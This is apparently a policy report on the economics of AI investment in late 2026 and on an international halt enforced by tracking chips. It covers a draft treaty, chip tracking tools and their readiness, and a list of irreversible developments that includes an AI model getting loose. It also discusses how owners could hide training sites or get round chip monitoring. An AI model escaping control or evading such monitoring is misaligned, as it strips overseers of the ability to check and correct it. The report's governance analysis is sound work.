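Alphabet's shares fell next, dropping 12.6% on 29 October after the company reported weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger cash shortfall. It was their worst day since the company listed more than 20 years ago. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day, so investors were worried about AI spending rather than the whole economy.

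A day later the rating agency S&P Global changed its outlook on Meta's debt from stable to negative, a warning that it might lower the rating. S&P expects Meta's debt, including data center leases, to exceed a year's earnings as soon as 2027, up from about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025. In the same week OpenAI cut its fundraising target to $20 billion and its valuation to $1.25 trillion (Ma, 2026, *AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street*).

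Lenders were also running short of capacity, and one large European bank was near the limit of what it could lend to technology companies (Ma, 2026, *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*). Part of the problem was that many companies were raising money at once. SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion in equity, and Oracle said it would raise $20 billion.

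The trouble reached Nvidia in November, and by the middle of the month Jensen Huang was no longer its chief executive. *Nvidia's Worst Losing Streak Since 2008 Now Has an SEC Problem* (South, 2026) describes a reported SEC investigation and a subpoena from California that came while the company's earnings were still rising fast.

Anthropic went public during the squeeze, pricing its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its expected range (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, the most in any IPO. The previous record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day up 17%, at just over $97, while American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

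Reports of Anthropic's total value differ. Scripps News gives $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives a lower value at a higher share price. The two must use different share counts, about 18 billion and 13 billion. The lower count probably leaves out shares that Anthropic has not yet issued, such as those covered by stock options.

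OpenAI was still trying to fill its round in early December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, reports that it had secured about $11 billion, extended the deadline and postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027. Investors complained about its spending and its unclear accounts. In September the company had told them that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who called OpenAI "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's offering. Even so, a valuation of $1.25 trillion is almost 50% more than OpenAI was worth after its fundraising early in the year.

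### Who had to care

Spending plans did not fall. After the October results, the hyperscalers expected to invest about $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Microsoft said its spending would accelerate, and S&P expects Meta's to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. These are plans and forecasts, and the companies won't report fourth-quarter spending until early 2027.

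The squeeze affected companies very differently, depending on how much of their spending they could pay for themselves. Alphabet's cash figures below come from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), and OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses come from Blakeley's *OpenAI's doom loop* (2026).

| Company | Can it pay for its own spending? | What it did in the squeeze |
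|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, it still earns more cash than it invests | Borrowed $25 billion |
| Alphabet | Not quite: it invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter and earned $42.3 billion in cash | Kept its plans |
| Meta | No: S&P expects shortfalls of $22 billion in 2026 and $71 billion in 2027 | Planned to raise $95 billion in equity |
| Anthropic | Nearly: it had an operating loss of $567 million last quarter | Raised $81.3 billion |
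| OpenAI | No: it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter | Secured $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted |
| CoreWeave | No: it plans to invest $35–39 billion on revenue of about $13 billion | Faced yields above 16% |

Meta's planned share sale would cover almost exactly the two years of shortfalls that S&P expects. The company told shareholders it would be prudent to raise the money before other companies took what was available. Fear of a capital shortage gave Meta a reason to raise money sooner, but did not lead it to spend less.

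CoreWeave has no such option. Even if it spent all its revenue on new equipment, it would have to raise about $24 billion elsewhere. At 16%, the interest on that would be $3.8 billion a year, or 30% of its revenue.

The gigawatt data center described earlier has a yearly bill of $9.3 billion, including $2 billion of interest at 8%. At 16% the bill would be $11.3 billion, so a fixed budget would buy 18% less compute. For a company whose compute otherwise grows fourfold a year, that is a delay of three to seven weeks. Doubling the price of electricity would delay it by one to three weeks.

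Few companies borrow at such rates, however. Bank of America analysts found that capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects that a supplier had guaranteed. While chips are scarce, other companies buy the ones CoreWeave can't afford. From late October to mid-November, the five companies that raised or planned to raise the most sought a total of about $260 billion. OpenAI was $19 billion short of its original target.

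### January 2025 and the telecom bust

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in stock market history. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could build a good model cheaply, AI companies would need fewer chips.

Chip buyers disagreed, and within two weeks Alphabet announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than in 2024. The four big hyperscalers spent roughly $410 billion in 2025, up from about $250 billion in 2024. Nvidia's share price had recovered by June.

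In the telecom bust, by contrast, investment fell along with share prices. In the late 1990s American telephone and cable companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that they expected to double every few months, but traffic grew much more slowly. Telecom shares lost about $2 trillion of value in the two years to mid-2002, and the industry shed about half a million jobs. Investment fell from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003.

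| | January 2025 | Telecom bust | Autumn 2026, so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in prices | $590 billion in one day | $2 trillion in two years | Nearly $500 billion in one day at Alphabet alone |
| Investment afterwards | Up by two thirds in a year | Down by half in three years | Plans up by at least a quarter for 2027 |
| Who paid for it | Companies with large profits | Companies with large debts | Both |
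| Was the equipment in use? | Yes, demand exceeded supply | No, most of the fibre was dark | Yes, demand exceeds supply |

The last two rows explain most of the difference. In January 2025 the fall hit the chip seller, while the buyers were paying out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, which DeepSeek hadn't touched. The telecom companies that lost value were also the ones doing the building. They needed new loans to keep going but had no paying traffic to show lenders.

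The 2026 boom has become somewhat more like the telecom boom. Hyperscalers have sold more than $350 billion of bonds this year, according to Blakeley. Suppliers are also financing their customers, as they did in the telecom boom. In 2000 the equipment maker Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales, and many of those customers went bankrupt.

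Nvidia's guarantees could reach $118 billion, about a quarter of its annual sales at the current rate. Up to $105 billion of that is for data center construction linked to OpenAI (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026). Blakeley quotes a *Financial Times* figure of over $530 billion, which includes promises to take over customers' leases and would exceed a year's sales. In mid-November Nvidia said that the OpenAI guarantee applies only once the project's financing, land, power and chips are on the way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). This condition makes the guarantee safer for Nvidia but less useful to a customer who can't find a lender.

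The main difference between 2026 and 2000 is that the chips are in use. But if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees just as its own sales were dropping.

### Would a crash slow AI?

A reader of Benjamin Todd's AI newsletter argued, in a debate with him, that a crash would slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. AI improves because compute and the number of researchers grow exponentially, and both depend on investment that also grows exponentially. AI progress would therefore be delayed even if investment only stopped growing.

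The earlier chip industry example gives a rough estimate of how much a crash would delay AI. If chip purchases froze at last year's level, the industry would own a quarter less compute after a year than it otherwise would, and AI would fall one to five months behind, depending on how much improvements in methods rely on compute. If purchases halved all at once, rather than gradually as telecom investment did, the delay would be two to eight months.

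Todd accepted that a lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but he doubted that a stock market crash would cause one. Hyperscalers' revenue holds up fairly well in bad times, so they could keep investing while their shares fell. Past spending has also paid for much of the coming growth, so a cut made now might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have attracted new money. The reader found the second point persuasive and became less worried about a downward spiral.

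Todd added that his first point had weakened since his original post, because hyperscalers now spend much more relative to their revenue and borrow a larger share of the money. The events of October support both the point and this qualification. Alphabet's share price collapsed without any cut to its plans, but a company with a cash shortfall can't ignore its investors indefinitely.

The other reply is that a crash doesn't destroy chips. After the telecom bust, a Singapore company paid $250 million for about 60% of Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on a worldwide fibre network. Cheap fibre helped the next generation of internet companies. If a neocloud failed, its lenders would sell its chips or keep renting them out, probably for less.

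If a surviving company bought a bankrupt gigawatt site, paying full price for the buildings but only 30% for the chips and servers, the site would cost about $4.3 billion a year to own and run at 8% interest, instead of $9.3 billion. A laboratory with a fixed budget could then afford more than twice as much compute.

Such bargains would not last as long as they did with fibre. A cable laid in 1999 still worked in 2009, but a five-year-old AI chip uses several times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Chip makers would also have cut production, so a glut would turn into a shortage after a few years. A crash would therefore tend to help the surviving laboratories at first and hold them back later. Google, which has its own chips and profits, would probably survive, and OpenAI would be less likely to.

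Chinese laboratories would lose less, since the state provides much of their money. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects American companies to respond to a crash by laying off staff, raising prices and turning to military contracts, while cheap Chinese models take over much of the world market. Its warning rests partly on the idea that language models had stopped improving much, which proved wrong in 2026, but its point about funding doesn't depend on that idea.

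### Rules that act on prices

No government would deliberately cause a crash to slow AI, but several ordinary financial rules affect what investors will pay. Limits on investing and lending directly affect how much money is available, while the three rules below change what investors know or have to buy.

**Risk disclosure.** American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks, and buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving the company meant to mislead. A private company like OpenAI generally doesn't have to file anything. Regulators could require large private developers to publish audited accounts, or chip makers to report how much of their sales they finance themselves.

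Better financial information doesn't always lower a company's valuation. Anthropic published its accounts in October and raised a record sum in November, while investors in OpenAI complained that they couldn't see its finances. If a disclosure rule alarmed lenders enough that they charged one percentage point more, the gigawatt site would cost 2.7% more and its owner would fall behind by three to seven days. The rule would mostly move money from weaker companies to stronger ones.

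Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. Critics of the boom think two or three years would be more realistic than the six Google assumes for its servers, because new generations arrive so quickly. For a gigawatt site with $35 billion of equipment, the yearly charge is $5.8 billion over six years and $11.7 billion over three, so a rule imposing three years would make AI look much less profitable.

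The rule would not take any cash from the company, though, and the charges would eventually total the same $35 billion. Lenders often judge a borrower by its earnings before depreciation, which wouldn't change. Professional investors can already do the calculation themselves. The rule might also be wrong, since companies are still renting out old chips while new ones are scarce.

Tax rules do affect cash. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. If they had to spread the deduction over five years, the owner of the gigawatt site would pay the same tax sooner, which would cost it about $1 billion in interest, or 2% of the price of the site. This would cause a delay of two to five days. Unless Congress limited the change to AI chips, it would also affect factories and farms.

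**Stock-index rules.** Funds that copy an index buy whatever is in it, so the providers of the main indexes influence demand for shares. They decide how soon a newly listed company can join, whether it must be profitable, and how much weight one company may have. Large technology companies now make up about a third of the S&P 500, according to Blakeley. An index provider could cap each company's weight or keep loss-making developers out for longer.

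The index money goes to existing shareholders, so it helps a developer only when the developer sells new shares. If a cap lowered Meta's share price by 10%, its planned share sale would raise $9.5 billion less, about 4% of what S&P expects Meta to invest in 2027. That would delay Meta by 5 to 11 days and would not delay companies that aren't selling shares.

These three rules do well on two of the four tests. A few bodies could adopt them: the SEC, the board that sets American accounting standards, Congress and a handful of index companies. Enforcement is cheap because companies already employ auditors. But leakage is very high, because investors anywhere in the world can buy the shares if they think the price has fallen too far, and the hyperscalers can pay for most of their chips regardless of their share prices.

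The side effects depend on how far prices fall. If done carefully, the rules could even protect savers. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering, about $16 billion of shares, for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and those buyers would benefit from honest accounts. A cap on index weights would leave pension savers less exposed to another one-day fall like Alphabet's.

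A fall in share prices large enough to slow AI would reduce household spending. If 40% of an American stock market worth roughly $70 trillion depends on AI, and that part lost a third of its value, shareholders would lose about $9 trillion on paper. Households tend to cut their spending by about three cents for each dollar their shares fall in value, so they would spend some $280 billion less in a year, nearly 1% of the economy. If the crash also stopped the growth in chip purchases, it would delay AI by one to five months, at a cost of roughly $55–200 billion per month of delay.

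That estimate leaves out bad loans and lost jobs. If CoreWeave defaulted and its lenders recovered 40% of what it owes, they would lose $30 billion. Some of those lenders are insurers and pension funds. A government also could not choose the size of the crash, or end it after gaining the time it wanted.

Share prices may matter more for how they respond to rules on other parts of the loop. Landymore lists fear of a regulatory crackdown, after Democrats won the midterm elections, among the reasons AI shares fell in November. If investors expected Congress to cap research compute or halt construction, they would immediately pay less for shares in AI companies, and companies that depend on outside funding would have to slow down before the law took effect. Google and Microsoft, which don't depend on it, could wait to see whether the law passed.

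## An international halt enforced by tracking chips

An American law to slow AI could frighten investors everywhere, but Chinese laboratories would not have to obey it. The value of any American slowdown therefore depends on how long the American lead would last. Governments that wanted more time than the lead provided would need an international agreement and a way to check that countries were complying.

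### How long the American lead would last

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese laboratories now train on the outputs of American models and use methods that Americans discovered, and neither source would improve during a halt.

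These figures imply that Chinese laboratories working alone would advance at a third to two thirds of the American speed. Tadepalli's equation for software progress gives a similar answer. With equally good researchers and a ninth of the compute, Chinese companies would improve their methods 37% as fast as American ones, and would need 11 to 22 months to close the gap.

The lead could run out sooner. Raschka's three-month gap is below the AI Futures Project's range, and American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. A model stolen just before the halt would wipe out the lead at once. For this reason, the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security could eventually leave the United States further ahead. But the lead could last longer than a year if AI took over most of the research, since progress would then depend more on chips.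 All of these estimates are guesses, because Chinese laboratories have never had to work without a leader to copy.

An American halt would thus delay the frontier by roughly a year, after which the leading laboratories would be Chinese. A partial slowdown might last longer. If Chinese companies can advance only half as fast as American ones on their own, American companies could slow to half speed without losing the lead, though copying would keep their rivals close behind. The United States could also speed up again if China was about to pass it, and China might slow down too.

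### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty text to be led by the United States and China. They think a pact between those two alone would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up, so they want nearly every country to join. The central rules limit training:

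| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, as further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and would have stopped DeepSeek-V3. Companies could keep running existing models for their customers.

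To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Large data centers could stay where they are, under the same owners, but people with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared site and use them remotely.

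Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until their installation at a declared site, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council that runs the treaty could also limit yearly output, so that no country could stockpile chips and then withdraw. Members would respond to violations first with sanctions, and could go as far as disrupting another country's project.

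The treaty would also restrict research. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a laboratory could use a legal run of 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ after a little over four years, or after about two and a half if they improved sixfold. The real times would be longer, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The limit would still have to keep falling, until governments had to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to make the limit last. They would have inspectors interview researchers, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier.

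Under the draft, the United States and China each have a veto on the council. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold alone in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either country could block a change the treaty needed to keep working, which is a weakness the draft's supporters would need to fix.

### New chips are easier to track than old ones

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft treaty, examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime. He considers new chips much easier to track than old ones. Nearly all new AI chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors would know where each one was made. Existing chips have already passed through distributors and second owners. Smugglers leave no sales records, and governments may refuse to let rivals look for chips inside military sites. According to Transformer's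 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell H100s that fall under American export controls.

Old chips without tracking devices would remain a problem even after they became a small share of the total, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total they are. In the earlier example, the industry owns 63 units of chips and doubles its purchases every year. If every new chip carried a tracking device from today, tracked chips would make up three quarters of the stock after two years, but 60 of the old units would still be running.

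Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centers, which makes a halt easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size, heat and power lines. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need three to eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, depending on how efficiently it ran. The sites that inspectors are most likely to miss are therefore too small to match today's frontier quickly, as long as methods don't improve much.

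### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, because the developer has to process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the whole model within a few months. Running the finished model takes only enough chips to hold it in memory and produce answers at a tolerable speed. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of four Nvidia B300s. It also fits in 16 H100s, the largest group the treaty would leave unmonitored. A company with millions of customers needs far more chips, but only because it runs many copies of the model at once.

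A halt works best if it comes before anyone trains a dangerous model. For Barnett, dangerous models include those that could speed up the development of a more dangerous successor. Ordinary training creates many copies on many machines, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Once such a model existed, inspectors would also have to watch how people used it, which is much harder than looking for large training runs.

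That point may already have passed. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance AI research much. AI has since taken over much more of that work, even if it has sped up overall progress only modestly. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore probably need to regulate how companies use their existing models, which the 2025 draft did not do.

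### What governments could lose for good

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of a halt, and grades how easily governments could undo each one:

| How easily governments could undo it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Methods improve until dangerous models need little compute; a new approach to AI needs far less compute or gets its abilities from longer running; someone trains a dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can survive without human help gets loose |
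| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts away from the United States and China, or the two go to war |
| Reversible | Owners find ways round the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

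The grades are Barnett's own judgements. Everything in the top row is knowledge or software, which people can copy and can't take back. Chips are physical, so a government that loses track of them can still search for them.

The bottom row lists the obstacles to a treaty today. No major government has offered to open its data centers to a rival. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so a refusal now need not be permanent. He also warns that no clear signal will show when an option disappears, and recommends acting before there is proof that it is about to. That advice assumes acting early has few downsides, which is true of counting chips but much less true of banning research.

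### Which tools are ready

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to monitor chips, check claims about them or enforce limits. The main ones are:

| Tool | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | Takes many people and can't watch everything all the time |
| Power use and satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
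| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | Miss chips that a developer owns itself |
| A registry of chips | A few years of engineering at most | Shows who owns a chip, not what it does |
| Software that checks a chip's location | A few years of engineering at most | Weaker against a government than against a smuggler |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Remote off-switches | Needs research | Few countries would let another hold the switch |

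To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. A chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways and can't go faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require American companies to verify where their exported chips are. The industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia had already built its own location technology (Nellis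 and Martina, Reuters, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*).

The bill would do less than a treaty needs. In the version a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require tracking and could choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could prepare for a predictable visit, so inspectors should come at random or with very little notice. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for it, stresses that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch. The American government would learn where a chip was but couldn't turn it off.

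In 2025, American calls for location checks on chips led Chinese regulators to question Nvidia. A treaty that reused these tools could meet the same suspicion. Two rival countries would both have to trust the device, so they would probably need to design and test it together.

The tools a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that building meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could add monitoring devices to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar "pause button" that combines registries, hardware limits and production quotas. They also concede that the hardware changes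 are the furthest from ready.

Monitors could separate training from ordinary use by limiting how fast chips exchange data, since training needs much faster connections. But developers are learning to train models over slow connections, which makes this method less dependable each year. A classifier that looks at power and network use can recognise AI training 95% of the time when the owner cooperates, but nobody has properly tested it against owners who try to hide it.

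### What a treaty would cost

A treaty would depend on two governments and a few factories because new chips are highly concentrated, though old ones are not. The draft's limit of 16 chips would cover universities and small companies as well as the hyperscalers.

Leakage would come from hidden chips, better methods and countries that stayed out. It should be low at first, because a secret project would need thousands of chips, scarce researchers and a lot of electricity. It would grow if research limits failed or if China's chip industry expanded beyond the inspectors' reach.

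Inspectors would be a small part of the cost. If governments gathered the chips into 1,000 sites and kept 20 inspectors at each, at $500,000 a year per inspector including equipment, they would spend $10 billion a year, about 1.4% of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026.

The side effects would be far larger. A halt meant to last for years would destroy the expectation of growth that supports AI shares. If those shares lost a third of their value, as in the crash described earlier, American households would spend about $280 billion less in a year. Adding the cost of inspectors brings the total to roughly $24 billion per month of delay, or $30 billion if a fifth of the effect were lost to leakage. The estimate leaves out losses in other countries and the cost of restricting what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could expose secrets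 and that a repressive government could misuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more.

The delay would also be much longer than under any national measure. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could last for years, possibly decades, but that chips would pile up in the meantime. If the agreement then collapsed, laboratories could use all of them at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without a treaty. The treaty could reduce this danger by limiting chip output, at the expense of chip makers.

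### Preparing now or switching off later

Countries that agreed to a halt without preparing for it would have no quick way to check what each other's chips were doing. The AI Futures Project warns that each might have to shut down the large majority of its chips for a while, so that inspectors would only need to confirm that they were off.

An idle gigawatt costs $24 million a day by the earlier figure, so shutting down 30 gigawatts for the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for gathering chips would cost about $86 billion. Customers would lose more, because even the old models would stop. If nobody trusted the monitoring for a full year, the idle equipment alone would cost about $260 billion.

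Suppose governments could avoid the 120-day shutdown by spending $1 billion a year on registries, location checks, trained inspectors and research on monitoring devices. The spending would be worthwhile if the chance of needing a halt in a given year were above about 1.2%. If preparation only halved the length of the shutdown, the chance would have to be twice as high. Someone who opposes a halt in all circumstances would still see the spending as a waste, or as a temptation to impose one. But the same records and inspectors would also help enforce export controls or a cap on research compute, so the case for them depends less on a treaty.

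Members of the AI Futures Project expect AI to fully automate software engineering between 2027 and 2030, and recommend aggressive pacing from about that point. Meters built into chips would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, even if companies started work on them now. A treaty signed before then would have to rely on inspectors, sales records and location checks, and would be easiest to enforce while most chips were still in a few large buildings.
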